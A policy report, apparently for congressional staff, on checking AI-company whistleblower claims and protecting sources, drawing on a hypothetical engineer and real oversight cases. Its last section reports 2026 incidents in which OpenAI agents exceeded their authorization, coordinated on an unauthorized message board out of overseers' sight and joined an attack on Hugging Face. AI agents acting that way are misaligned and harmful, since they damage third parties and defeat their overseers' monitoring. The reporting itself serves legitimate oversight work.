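When POGO investigates a disclosure itself, it follows the same practices as journalists and tries to document the problem's severity, extent and effects. A tip can be right about one of these and badly exaggerate another.

### What did the source actually see?

The answer to one question from the first call, how the source learned what she knows, usually divides a tip into parts of very different quality. Suppose a committee has taken the case of Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, and its investigators go through her account claim by claim:

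| What Ruth says | How she knows | What could confirm it without her |
|---|---|---|
| The company promised two weeks of testing | She read its public statement | The statement |
| The test stopped after four days | She was working on it | Test logs |
| Managers stopped it to protect the launch date | A colleague told her | Messages about the decision, or an interview with a manager |
| The model could help people break into networks | Her professional judgment | The test results and an outside expert |
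| Her bad review was retaliation | She infers it from the timing | Earlier reviews, and the date of the first draft |

Ruth saw the test stop, but she doesn't know why. Perhaps another team finished it, or the company switched to a faster method. Staff should ask her how the company would defend itself, because it is better to hear that defense before the Member makes a public statement than after.

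The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests asking the whistleblower to write a timeline of events and a summary of the evidence. If Ruth's manager drafted the bad review before she objected to the shortened test, her retaliation claim becomes much weaker, though her claim about the test doesn't. Staff can also compare the dates in the timeline with the company's records. People often misremember dates, so one error doesn't mean that Ruth is lying, but it is better for staff to find it before the company's lawyers do.

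The Signals Network says offices often vet a source's motives carefully because a company might involve the Member in a lawsuit. But motive is a poor guide to whether a claim is true, because someone furious about a performance review can still describe a safety test accurately, and a sincere person can misunderstand one. A source's grudge is mainly a reason for staff to look harder for evidence from elsewhere.

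### Finding evidence that doesn't depend on the source

A second source helps only if that person has separate knowledge. If two of Ruth's colleagues say managers stopped the test to protect the launch, but both heard it from the same person, the claim has only one source, whom investigators have not yet interviewed. When a whistleblower wants to keep their name private, GAO suggests asking whether any colleagues would be comfortable speaking and finding out whether the problem is widespread. Former employees may talk more freely because they no longer have a job there to lose, though they may still have confidentiality agreements.

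Ruth's list of relevant documents, the "roadmap" that the Ombuds office recommends, helps staff write a precise request to the company and check the response. If Ruth lists a test report and the company leaves it out, staff know to ask again.

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds encourages whistleblowers to go further and draft questions for staff. This can save an overworked aide many hours. But an aide who relies on those questions may miss whatever the source missed, so staff should add some whose answers could prove the source wrong. In Ruth's case, they should ask whether anyone continued the test after her team stopped.

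Committees can also interview people on the record. In a transcribed interview, a stenographer records the questions and answers, and staff from both parties can normally take part. A deposition is similar, but the witness is under oath, and the committee can compel it with a subpoena. Lying to a committee's investigators can be a crime even without an oath, so witnesses have more reason to be careful than they do on an informal call.

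Interviewing a whistleblower with the other party in the room can be uncomfortable, but it is a useful test of the tip. *Jim Jordan's first FBI whistleblowers face scrutiny from skeptical Democrats* (Grayer and Treene) reports that when Jordan, the Republican chairman of House Judiciary, said dozens of FBI whistleblowers had come to his office, three had sat for private interviews with committee staff. Democrats questioned whether they were really whistleblowers and whether their testimony was relevant. Party interest may explain some of that skepticism, but a chair who hears the objections in private can deal with them before a public hearing.

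Serious checking takes a lot of work. In the 1980s, a Senate subcommittee investigated how the company Wedtech had kept its government small-business designation long after it should have lost it. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) reports that the subcommittee conducted more than 150 interviews, reviewed over 30 boxes of documents and fought the White House for its records. A Member office with one technology aide couldn't run an investigation that large.

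### Asking experts, GAO or an agency

POGO tells staff to check an issue with government agencies, GAO, inspectors general, academics, public interest groups and reporters who cover the subject. In Ruth's case, an outside researcher could tell the committee whether four days of testing was enough. But many of the people best qualified to judge work for AI developers, take money from them or hope to work for them later. An expert might also recognize the company from a detailed description. Staff can reduce both problems by asking several experts about a hypothetical test, without naming the developer.

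GAO can investigate more deeply, but it prioritizes studies required by law and requests from committee leaders, and its studies usually take months. It could examine whether AI developers in general keep their testing promises, but it couldn't realistically check Ruth's claim before a launch three weeks away.

An agency with its own engineers and legal access to the company is often the best option for checking a tip, as the FAA was for some of the aviation claims. But once the agency has the information, it may open its own investigation and contact the company when it chooses. The source should understand this before agreeing to share the information with it.

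### How checking can expose the source

Almost every way of confirming Ruth's account risks revealing to someone else that Congress has it. If an investigator calls one of the five colleagues who also know when the test stopped, that person may tell a manager. If the committee asks the company for a document that only Ruth's team has seen, the company's lawyers will know to look for the source on that team.

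The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises staff to look for ways to confirm a claim without connecting it to the whistleblower. Ruth's investigators could:

- start with the company's public statements and with people who have already left
- request testing records for every model the company released that year
- send the same letter to several AI developers, so that no single company seems to be the target.

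These precautions have drawbacks. A whole year of records takes far longer to read than one test report, and the launch is close. A letter to several developers also makes work for companies that may have done nothing wrong.

The safest approach is usually to treat the tip as a lead and build the public case from other evidence. If the company's logs show that the test lasted four days, the committee doesn't need to quote Ruth or mention that it had a source. Her managers may still suspect her, especially if she was the only person who objected.

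Sometimes staff can't get independent evidence without exposing the source. If that happens with Ruth, they should explain the choice to her and let her make it. If she decides to stay hidden, the committee may have to drop the claim or describe it more cautiously than she would like.

### The Instagram test account

Staff can check some claims without the source's help. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published stories based on internal Facebook documents, including research on how Instagram, which Facebook owned, affected teenage girls. The whistleblower who supplied the documents was still anonymous, and had also given documents to Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a consumer protection subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee.

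Blumenthal's staff tested what Instagram would recommend to a child. They registered an account as a 13-year-old girl and followed a few easy-to-find accounts on extreme dieting and eating disorders. Blumenthal said at the 30 September hearing that within a day Instagram was recommending only harmful accounts (transcribed by Rev, 2021). Axios' *Senators grill Facebook over Instagram's impact on teens* (2021) describes those accounts as promoting self-harm and eating disorders.

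Others soon supported the finding:

- Instagram acknowledged to CNN that the recommended accounts broke its rules and shouldn't have been on the platform, according to ABC 17 News.
- CNN repeated the experiment, as SouthGATV's *See how Instagram promoted pages glorifying eating disorders to teen accounts* notes.
- Frances Haugen, who by then had identified herself as the whistleblower, testified that Facebook's researchers had run gentler versions. They started from interests such as healthy recipes and still saw the account pushed toward extreme dieting, according to Senator Blumenthal's office.
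- Blumenthal's staff created another account in December, and its recommendations all promoted eating disorders within an hour, according to a later statement from Senator Blumenthal's office.

By the December hearing, several senators had run similar tests with fake accounts. Michigan Public (2021) reports that in many cases the accounts were quickly shown content glorifying anorexia and other eating disorders.

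This clever check required a phone but no technical training. It put Haugen at no additional risk because the staff used nothing that only an insider would know. Facebook could dispute what the result meant, but couldn't easily deny the result itself because any journalist could reproduce it.

The test showed that Instagram could recommend dangerous accounts to a user who had already followed similar ones. It didn't show how often this happened to real teenagers, or whether the recommendations made them ill. The choice of starting accounts also mattered a great deal. Blumenthal said they concerned extreme dieting and eating disorders, while SouthGATV's summary mentions only exercise and dieting. The result would be more alarming if the starting accounts were that mild. The test would have been stronger with several test accounts that had different starting interests, and a published record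 of each step.

The test gave lawmakers a reason to trust one part of the whistleblower's account and gave the company a specific result to explain. The committee still needed Facebook's internal research to address the broader question of harm to teenagers.

### The claims about access to TikTok data

A former TikTok employee's claims were much harder to check. In March 2023, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen about the allegations. The whistleblower said TikTok's controls on American users' data were far weaker than the company claimed, and that engineers in China could easily switch to that data with an internal tool.

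The claims were important because TikTok was trying at the time to avoid a ban by promising to wall off American data from ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, under a plan called Project Texas. Yellen chaired the government committee that was reviewing TikTok's ownership.

The Washington Post reported that month on a former TikTok risk manager who had met with congressional investigators. He argued that Project Texas couldn't work unless the app was completely re-engineered. He also gave the newspaper a snippet of code that he said could connect TikTok to Toutiao, a Chinese news app owned by ByteDance.

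Staff could check the background to these claims fairly well. They could confirm where a source had worked and when, and they could compare the account with evidence that was already public:

- In June 2022, BuzzFeed News published leaked recordings of meetings in which TikTok employees said colleagues in China had access to American data.
- TikTok told senators soon afterward that employees in China could get some of this data if they went through its controls.
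- In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees had improperly obtained data on journalists while looking for the source of leaks.
- TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told a House committee in March 2023 that the company still had some older American data to delete before Project Texas would be complete.

All of this made it credible that people in China had been able to see American data, but it didn't settle the more specific claims. Staff would have needed the tool's permission settings and access logs to find out whether an engineer could open the data without approval. To judge the code, they would have needed to know whether TikTok still ran it and what it connected to. Staff can't get this information from an interview, and a few lines of code can easily mislead even an expert who can't see the surrounding system.

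TikTok disputed the claims on these points. It said the tools in Hawley's letter were for analysis and didn't by themselves give anyone access to data. It said the Toutiao reference was only a leftover name in the code, and that the former risk manager had left long before Project Texas took its final form. WIRED later examined a TikTok whistleblower's claims and asked in its headline whether they added up.

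The company's denials weren't proof either, since TikTok had an obvious interest in the answer and had already had to admit to misuse of data. But the point about timing was serious, because a former employee can accurately describe a system as it was on the day he left, and the company may have changed it since. Staff in that position should give the date of the source's knowledge whenever they repeat the claim, and ask to have someone the company doesn't control demonstrate it on the live system.

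Hawley's decision to write to Yellen was reasonable because her committee could demand technical information from TikTok that an individual senator couldn't. But the public heard the allegations long before anyone with access could report on them. Many AI safety claims would raise the same difficulty, because the logs, test results and unreleased models are inside the company.

### The FBI record about the Bidens

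On 20 July 2023, Senator Grassley published an FBI record that contained a false accusation against President Joe Biden. The record was an FD-1023, a form on which agents write down what a confidential informant tells them. Filling one in doesn't mean the FBI believes the informant.

The form dated from June 2020. The informant said executives at Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, had told him years earlier that they paid $5 million each to Biden and his son Hunter. Grassley said he obtained the document through legally protected disclosures from Justice Department whistleblowers. The whistleblowers gave him a genuine document but weren't the source of the accusation in it.

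Grassley said he released it so Americans could read it themselves, after the FBI had resisted giving Congress an unredacted copy. He also wanted to know what the Justice Department and the FBI had done to investigate. In a Fox News interview the month before, he said he wasn't interested in whether the accusation was accurate, because his responsibility was to make sure the FBI did its job.

This argument has some merit. Congress can ask whether the FBI looked into an allegation without first proving that the allegation is true, and the FBI had treated the informant as credible. The release may also have had some effect, since that same month the FBI asked prosecutors to help investigate the claim.

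Prosecutors working for special counsel David Weiss concluded that the informant, Alexander Smirnov, had made up his claim, and they charged him in February 2024. They used his travel records and messages to show that he first met Burisma's executives in 2017, after Biden had left the vice presidency, so the conversations he reported couldn't have happened when he said they did. In December 2024, Smirnov pleaded guilty to causing the creation of a false federal record and to tax evasion, and in January 2025 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

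The Justice Department changed its position after Trump returned to office. In April 2025 it joined Smirnov's lawyers in asking the court to release him while he appealed, and said it was reviewing the government's theory of the case. The judge denied the request. The result of the appeal was not confirmed as of early December 2026.

Grassley's staff probably couldn't have uncovered the lie, because they didn't have Smirnov's travel records. But Grassley could have described the record in general terms, demanded the investigative file to see how the FBI had handled the accusation, and left out the bribery story until someone had checked it. Instead, Republicans cited the story in their case for impeaching Biden, and many people heard it months before they heard it was false.

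The FBI had also objected that publication could endanger its informant. He has since admitted lying, which makes the objection look weaker, but nobody in Congress knew in July 2023 that he had lied. If he had been telling the truth, the release would have put him at risk without helping to confirm his account.

Staff who receive an internal document from an AI developer could make the same mistake. They might confirm that a memo calling a model dangerous is authentic, that its author worked on the model and that executives received it. The author could still have misread the test results, so staff would need to check those too.

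## How well can Congress protect a source's identity?

Congress can usually keep its records from a company, but it can't stop the company from working out who spoke. The House bars its Members and staff from publicly naming many whistleblowers, although that rule may not cover an employee of an AI developer. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises House staff to tell sources that confidentiality is "never 100% secure."

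### The House rule against naming a whistleblower

The main protection is clause 21 of Rule XXIII, the code of conduct of the U.S. House of Representatives. The House added the clause on 4 January 2021 together with clause 20, which concerns retaliation, and a Republican majority kept both in 2025. They will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the new House adopts them again.

In the House of Representatives, Clause 21 forbids Members, officers and employees to "knowingly and willfully disclose publicly" a whistleblower's identity or "personally identifiable information". The ban doesn't apply if the person has given "express written consent" beforehand or has already chosen to go public. A committee chair may also name someone after two-thirds of the committee's members vote that doing so is in the public interest. Before that vote, the committee should warn the person and provide a written explanation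 if it can, unless a warning would jeopardize an investigation.

On most committees, Democrats would need some Republican votes to reach the two-thirds required to name a source. They will hold about 60% of House seats in January, and committee seats roughly follow the balance of the whole House.

The rule protects only people who report wrongdoing under three laws for federal and intelligence employees, or under another federal law that gives people a right to make "protected disclosures to Congress." An engineer at a publicly traded company who reports that it misled shareholders is probably covered through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Ruth, whose warning is about a shortened hacking test, may not be, because there is still no whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a right to report AI dangers to Congress, which would bring her under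 clause 21 without any change to the House's rules.

| What someone in the House does | Does clause 21 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Names Ruth in a press release without her consent | Only if a federal law protects her disclosure to Congress |
| Publishes a detail that only Ruth could have known | Probably, if a law protects her and the aide knows the detail identifies her |
| Tells another congressional office who she is | No, because the disclosure isn't public |
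| Tells her employer privately | Apparently not, for the same reason |
| Leaves her name in a published document by mistake | Probably not, because the disclosure has to be knowing and willful |

Other House policies partly fill the gap. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Information Security Overview* (2021) explains that House security policy requires extra protection for information that an identifiable person provides in confidence. Ruth's caseworker therefore has to guard her file even if no whistleblower law applies. An office that adopts the Ombuds' confidentiality template also agrees to assume that all whistleblower information is sensitive.

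Clause 20 protects Ruth less than its subject suggests. It bars people in the House from retaliating against anyone who gives truthful information to the House Ethics Committee, two offices that handle complaints about ethics and working conditions in Congress, or law enforcement. It doesn't mention Member offices or other committees. It also binds only people who work for the House, so it can't stop an AI developer from firing someone.

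The House enforces its own code of conduct, normally through the Ethics Committee. The National Whistleblower Center lists the possible penalties as a fine, reprimand, censure or expulsion. There seems to be no public case of the House punishing anyone under clause 21. People may be obeying the rule, but it is also hard to prove who leaked a name and that the leak was deliberate. Even a successful complaint would come after the whistleblower had been exposed, and the whistleblower can't sue for a breach of a House rule.

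### What the Senate has

The Senate doesn't seem to have a rule specifically about whistleblowers' identities. Steny Hoyer, then the House majority leader, pushed for clause 21 and hoped the Senate would adopt something similar, according to Whistleblower Network News.

The closest equivalent is Senate Rule XXIX. Under it, senators who reveal the Senate's confidential business, including committee business, can be expelled, and employees who do so can be fired. The rule exists to protect the Senate's secrets, so it could help Ruth only if the committee had treated her account as confidential.

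Confidentiality is also hard to enforce. In 1991 Anita Hill told Senate Judiciary Committee staff in confidence that Clarence Thomas, a Supreme Court nominee, had sexually harassed her when he was her boss at two federal agencies. Someone leaked her account to reporters days before the Senate was due to vote on Thomas, and she ended up testifying on national television. The Senate appointed a special counsel to investigate, but he couldn't find the source of the leak.

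### The naming of the Ukraine whistleblower

Lawmakers sometimes name suspected whistleblowers publicly. In August 2019 an intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. The official wanted to stay anonymous, but conservative media soon published a name, and some of Trump's supporters in Congress repeated it.

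Representative Louie Gohmert of Texas said the alleged whistleblower's name during a House Judiciary Committee session in December 2019. The next month, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky included it in a written question for the impeachment trial. Chief Justice John Roberts, who was presiding, declined to read the question aloud, so Paul read it to reporters. In February he said the name on the Senate floor. Paul argued that his question hadn't called the person a whistleblower, and neither chamber punished him or Gohmert.

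Clause 21 didn't exist yet. It would cover a similar complaint today, because one of the three laws it names is the law for intelligence whistleblowers. But a Member who repeated a name from the news could argue that he hadn't "knowingly" revealed anything, because nobody had confirmed the name. The Ethics Committee would then have to decide whether a guess counts as knowing, and it might have to confirm the whistleblower's identity first. A senator could still do what Paul did without breaking any known rule about whistleblowers.

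An employee of an AI company is less likely to attract that much attention, but AI policy has become partisan. A lawmaker who thinks a warning is exaggerated could easily decide that the public deserves to know who made it.

### Can a company demand its documents back?

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives sources some of their best protection, though it also lets a senator name someone on the floor without fear of a lawsuit. Under the Clause, nobody may question lawmakers "in any other Place" about their speeches and debates in Congress. Courts have extended this to all "legislative acts," including investigations, and to the aides who help with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017) explains that the protection is absolute where the Clause applies, so judges don't weigh it against a company's need for the information.

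The tobacco company Brown & Williamson tested this in the 1990s. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, had copied confidential papers while working on the company's lawsuits. The papers indicated that the company's top executives had known for 30 years that smoking was addictive and dangerous, and had hidden the evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen Don’t Have to Return Tobacco Documents, Court Rules* (1995). The law firm sued Williams in 1993, and a Kentucky court ordered him to return any papers he still had and not to disclose what he had learned.

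Some of the papers reached a House subcommittee in 1994 anyway. Its chairman, Henry Waxman, said in a radio interview that they were "evidently stolen" from a law firm. Within two weeks the company had obtained subpoenas for the copies held by Waxman and Ron Wyden. Wyden, who was then in the House and now helps lead the Senate whistleblower caucus, had promised confidentiality to the person who supplied the papers.

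A federal judge threw out the subpoenas in June 1994, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed the following year. The company had argued that it only wanted to copy its own papers and that this would hardly disturb Congress. Silberman (1995), in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., Appellant, v. Merrell Williams, et al., Appellees*, wrote for the court that the amount of disruption did not matter, and that even knowing which papers Congress held would give outsiders clues about what it was doing.

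This case is a strong precedent for a source like Ruth. If her employer sued her and demanded that a committee hand over her emails, the House's lawyers could cite it and would probably win in Washington.

The ruling protected the congressional files but not Williams. After the papers reached Congress and the press, the Kentucky court ordered him to give a deposition, and the company also obtained court orders for subpoenas to news organizations. Silberman had little sympathy for the argument that handing over the papers would discourage future sources, because he saw no reason to encourage people to steal documents for Congress.

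The court also didn't have to decide whether a company could use a subpoena to identify an unknown source, because Richard Scruggs, a lawyer for people suing tobacco companies, had already come forward as the person who delivered the papers. Silberman left open whether the owner of stolen documents could recover them from Congress in a different case, and he suggested that lawmakers might face prosecution for knowingly receiving stolen property. These questions matter less if Ruth follows the usual advice and holds back the test logs.

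### Where the legal protection is weaker

Criminal investigators are better placed than a company's lawyers to learn a source's identity from Congress. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed a grand jury to ask how Senator Mike Gravel had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Silberman thought the Speech or Debate Clause might offer less protection against a criminal investigation like that one than against a private lawsuit.

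How well Congress can protect a source could also depend on where the case is. In Washington, Congress can withhold written legislative materials from investigators, a rule that Rogers (2007) restated for the D.C. Circuit after the FBI searched a congressman's office. The Congressional Research Service notes that two other appeals courts disagree, at least in criminal cases, and let the government look at such documents but not use them as evidence. One of those courts, the Ninth Circuit, covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. If Ruth's employer accused her of stealing trade secrets and prosecutors there took up the case, they might see her messages to Congress.

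The Clause also doesn't cover many services for constituents, which the Supreme Court has described as "political in nature." So if a caseworker files Ruth's message as an employment dispute, the House's lawyers may find it harder to argue that the message belongs to an investigation. An office that intends to do oversight should record that purpose early. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds recommends using sensitive material only in ways that the Clause protects, and warns that staff could still have to testify or produce records in a criminal or civil case.

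It is also uncertain whether privilege covers informal inquiries. In 2022 the FBI seized the phone of Representative Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, while investigating efforts to overturn the 2020 election. Perry claimed his messages to officials and private citizens were privileged because he was gathering information. The trial judge, Beryl Howell, held that such "informal factfinding" never qualifies without the House's authorization. She let him withhold only 161 of the disputed records in full and three in part, according to a later opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

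Roll Call's *Appeals court limits search of Rep. Scott Perry’s cell phone* (2023) reports that the appeals court reversed her blanket rule. But the court didn't accept Perry's blanket claim either. In its opinion, Rao (2023) called the category he wanted to protect "capacious." Gregory Katsas, another judge on the panel, wrote separately that the ruling left room to protect "informal, non-coercive information gathering," according to Courthouse News Service. An engineer's first call to a Member's office could well be among the cases the ruling leaves uncertain, while a committee that has already opened an investigation has a stronger claim to protection.

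The Clause is weaker still when investigators suspect the staff themselves. In April 2013, several hedge funds appeared to trade on an early tip about Medicare payments. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces insider trading laws, subpoenaed the House Ways and Means Committee and Brian Sutter, the staff director of its health subcommittee. The House's lawyers refused to comply, arguing that talking to lobbyists was "a normal and routine part of Committee information-gathering" (quoted in The Intercept's *Congress Moves Again to Block Investigation of Congressional Insider Trading*, 2015).

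The Southern District of New York (2015) accepted that the committee collects information from lobbyists and others outside its formal investigations. But in November 2015 Judge Paul Gardephe rejected the claim that the House could ignore the subpoenas entirely. Morgan Lewis' *Constitutional Limitations on SEC Investigation of a House Committee* (2016) explains that he ordered the committee and Sutter to comply except where the Clause protected the material. The House appealed, and Perkins Coie, a law firm that followed the case, reports that he put his order on hold during the appeal. The ruling is one trial judge's view and doesn't bind other courts.

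Under his approach, what Ruth told a committee for an investigation would probably stay private, but an aide's message to an investor about it might not. News that a major AI model is unsafe could move share prices, so a careless aide could bring the SEC into a case that involves a confidential source.

The Clause's protection belongs to Congress, which can also use it to withhold evidence that a whistleblower needs. Suppose Ruth sues for retaliation and has to prove that she contacted her Representative before her bad review. The office could refuse to produce its record of the call, even if it sympathized with her. She therefore needs her own dated note of each contact, stored where her employer can't reach it.

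### Public records requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a company, request records from federal agencies. It doesn't apply to Congress, so Ruth's employer can't use it to ask a committee for her emails.

Copies that leave Congress are less secure. If a committee sends Ruth's account to an agency, the agency's copy may become a public record unless Congress has made clear that it still controls the document. The agency can usually black out her name for privacy reasons, but it may not realize that a technical detail also identifies her. Staff can reduce this risk by marking the document with restrictions before sending it.

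Committee files eventually become public. The National Archives generally opens House records after 30 years, or after 50 for investigative files with sensitive personal information. That is long enough that disclosure won't matter to most sources.

### What the new encrypted tools hide

The House introduced three tools in 2025: the Signal messaging app for House devices, an intake form for Members' websites and another form for committees. Devine and colleagues describe all three as end-to-end encrypted, which normally means only the sender and recipient can read a message. This seems to overstate the committee form's protection. In a more detailed description, the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds mentions encryption only in transit and in storage, so people who administer the system may still be able to open a tip.

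| Tool | What it hides | What can still expose a source |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The content of messages, calls and files | The app on her phone, messages saved on either person's phone, and her number if she hasn't hidden it |
| Form on a Member's website | The tip on its way to the office's correspondence system | Her visit to the website, and anyone in the office with access to the tip |
| Committee form | The tip in transit and in storage | Her visit to the website, staff with access, and possibly administrators |

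Encryption does little to protect a source if the employer controls the device. Monitoring software on a company laptop can record what Ruth types before it is encrypted. If she uses her own phone on the office Wi-Fi, the company probably can't read the form, but its network records may show that she visited her Representative's website at 2:14 p.m. The visit would look innocent on most days, but more suspicious if a letter from the same Representative arrived a week later.

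Signal keeps very little information about its users, so a subpoena to Signal would reveal almost nothing about Ruth's conversations. But the app can't protect her from a user's mistake. In March 2025, senior Trump administration officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where they were discussing military strikes. A congressional aide could just as easily send Ruth's message to the wrong colleague.

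For the most sensitive cases, the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests methods such as meeting in person or using the mail. The House blocked USB storage on its computers in March 2021, so memory sticks are a bad choice.

### Why House accounts matter

Staff should use official House accounts even when personal ones would be quicker. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds explains that if someone subpoenas a House-contracted account, the House's general counsel learns of it and can go to court. An aide who needs a large file should therefore send the source a link to upload it to the House's Dropbox account, rather than download it from the source's account.

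If prosecutors obtain records from an aide's personal account, the aide may not find out until years later. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that prosecutors investigating leaks had obtained communications records of two Members of Congress and 43 congressional staff members in 2017 and 2018. The records could show who had been in touch with whom, and when, but didn't contain the text of messages. One of those affected was Jason Foster, who had been Grassley's chief investigator and later founded Empower Oversight. Google told him in 2023 about a 2017 demand for his records.

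A list of contacts can be enough to identify a whistleblower. Staff can reduce the risk on their side by using House accounts, but this doesn't protect the source's own records. If Ruth calls a committee from her mobile phone, her phone company has a record of the call, and her employer might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit against her.

### When the facts identify the source

Staff can follow every rule and still expose a source. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that when few people know about a problem, a whistleblower's "facts are their signature." Documents can also contain identifying details, such as tracked changes or a photo's location data, which staff should remove before sharing anything.

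Details that look safe on their own can also identify a source in combination. Of the six people who know when Ruth's test ended, perhaps three saw the final report, and only one of those three was in the meeting where managers discussed the launch date. A letter that mentioned all three facts would identify her. Clause 21 permits the House to publish "substantive information" that doesn't identify the source, but an aide can't judge whether information would identify Ruth without asking her how many people knew each fact.

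Brown & Williamson had a head start of this kind. Days before the subpoenas, Waxman wrote to the company asking for the studies from its 1960s nicotine research, which he said his subcommittee had "recently learned" about. The company already knew that Williams had copied its papers, so it had an obvious suspect. Staff who write to an AI developer usually don't know what its managers already suspect.

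Access logs can also help identify a source. In 2017 a news site showed the National Security Agency a leaked report to check that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it, and the agency's records showed that six people had. A search of their computers found that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site about something else. She went to prison. A committee that asks an AI developer to authenticate a memo could set off the same kind of search, and the developer may know exactly who opened the file. The search can extend to personal devices too. OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 followed checks of phones.

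Ruth's managers could also fire her without proof that she was the source. If she sued for retaliation, she would normally have to show that they knew or suspected she had reported the problem. To do that, she would probably have to confirm that she was the source.

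## How have AI insiders' warnings reached Congress so far?

Most of the warnings known to have reached Congress from inside AI companies came through the press, social media or the companies' own publications. The clearest exception is a 2024 complaint about OpenAI's employment agreements, because Grassley's office had a copy before the public did.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

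In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They said its agreements could stop staff from warning regulators, because they required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up SEC rewards for useful tips. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

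The complaint also went to Grassley's office, which passed a copy to reporters, and the main claims were in the news by the middle of the month. The whistleblowers didn't reveal their names, and it isn't publicly known whether they reached Grassley through his web form, a lawyer or someone his staff already knew. The case shows that his office can receive a disclosure about an AI developer, but not how an employee without connections could send one.

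Other lawmakers seem to have relied on the news, as there was no central office to share disclosures. Whistleblower Network News reports that five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July. By then the press had covered the SEC complaint, and the Washington Post had reported employees' warnings that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman that summer, citing articles from the New York Times, Reuters and CNBC.

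In June 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published an open letter. They wanted the companies themselves to become more open to criticism, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter was not a report to Congress, but some former AI staff spoke to senators directly at a public hearing that September.

### What lawmakers learned about the Hugging Face breach

The first congressional letters about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied largely on what the companies had announced. According to Blumenthal (2026), OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. Ten days later Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House's cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Altman, citing OpenAI's post and a news article (Ogles, 2026).

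Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for a hearing after an executive at another company, Modal Labs, spoke to Reuters. The executive said the same OpenAI model had exploited a customer's vulnerable code on Modal's platform. He did not work for OpenAI, and he too took his account to a news agency.

On 10 August, Casar then led dozens of lawmakers in writing directly to the developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), they complained that the company had not released the relevant logs. Both companies replied, but neither provided the logs. According to Casar's follow-up letter, OpenAI pointed him to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and outside assessments. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About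 Major Security Lapses* (2026), his office called both answers insufficient. Anthropic, for example, had not told him how often the models it used internally had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year.

OpenAI's reply of 31 August also left out a warning from its own staff, as Casar and his colleagues noted in a later letter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The letter cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

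Casar had asked OpenAI about the incident, but he learned about the warnings from a newspaper. If either employee had spoken to his office, his staff could have asked OpenAI about them in August. They might even have asked about monitoring before the attack.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was "correct."

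Lawmakers responded within two days. The reaction was wider than the reaction to earlier warnings from AI staff and included people who rarely took a strong position on AI, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker to call a special session. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, discussed legislation on catastrophic AI risks on a daytime talk show. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up."

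Coxon didn't have to pick a committee or hope that a caseworker would recognize his message. But he had to give his name, which is a lot to ask of someone who, unlike him, wants to keep working in the industry. His post was also mainly an expert's judgment about danger, so lawmakers could respond without checking documents, which they would have to do for a claim like Ruth's.

Coxon's alarm came partly from a report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published on the Hugging Face attack. He told the Wall Street Journal that the report had been a turning point for him. Hindustan Times ran the Journal's article in India as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

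### Where did Hawley's "new, disturbing evidence" come from?

Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September to open his subcommittee's inquiry. He said "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted it and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide records, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The evidence he is known to have used was already public, although his phrase could suggest a confidential source.

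Much of the information came from METR, a nonprofit. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that Hawley cited METR's assessment of 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent six days at OpenAI for the assessment. They found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack.

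Hawley's most serious charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR hadn't established when OpenAI found out, so he needed another source. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* traces the charge to OpenAI's own account, also published on 26 August, which said an internal team had seen an agent use an unauthorized message board.

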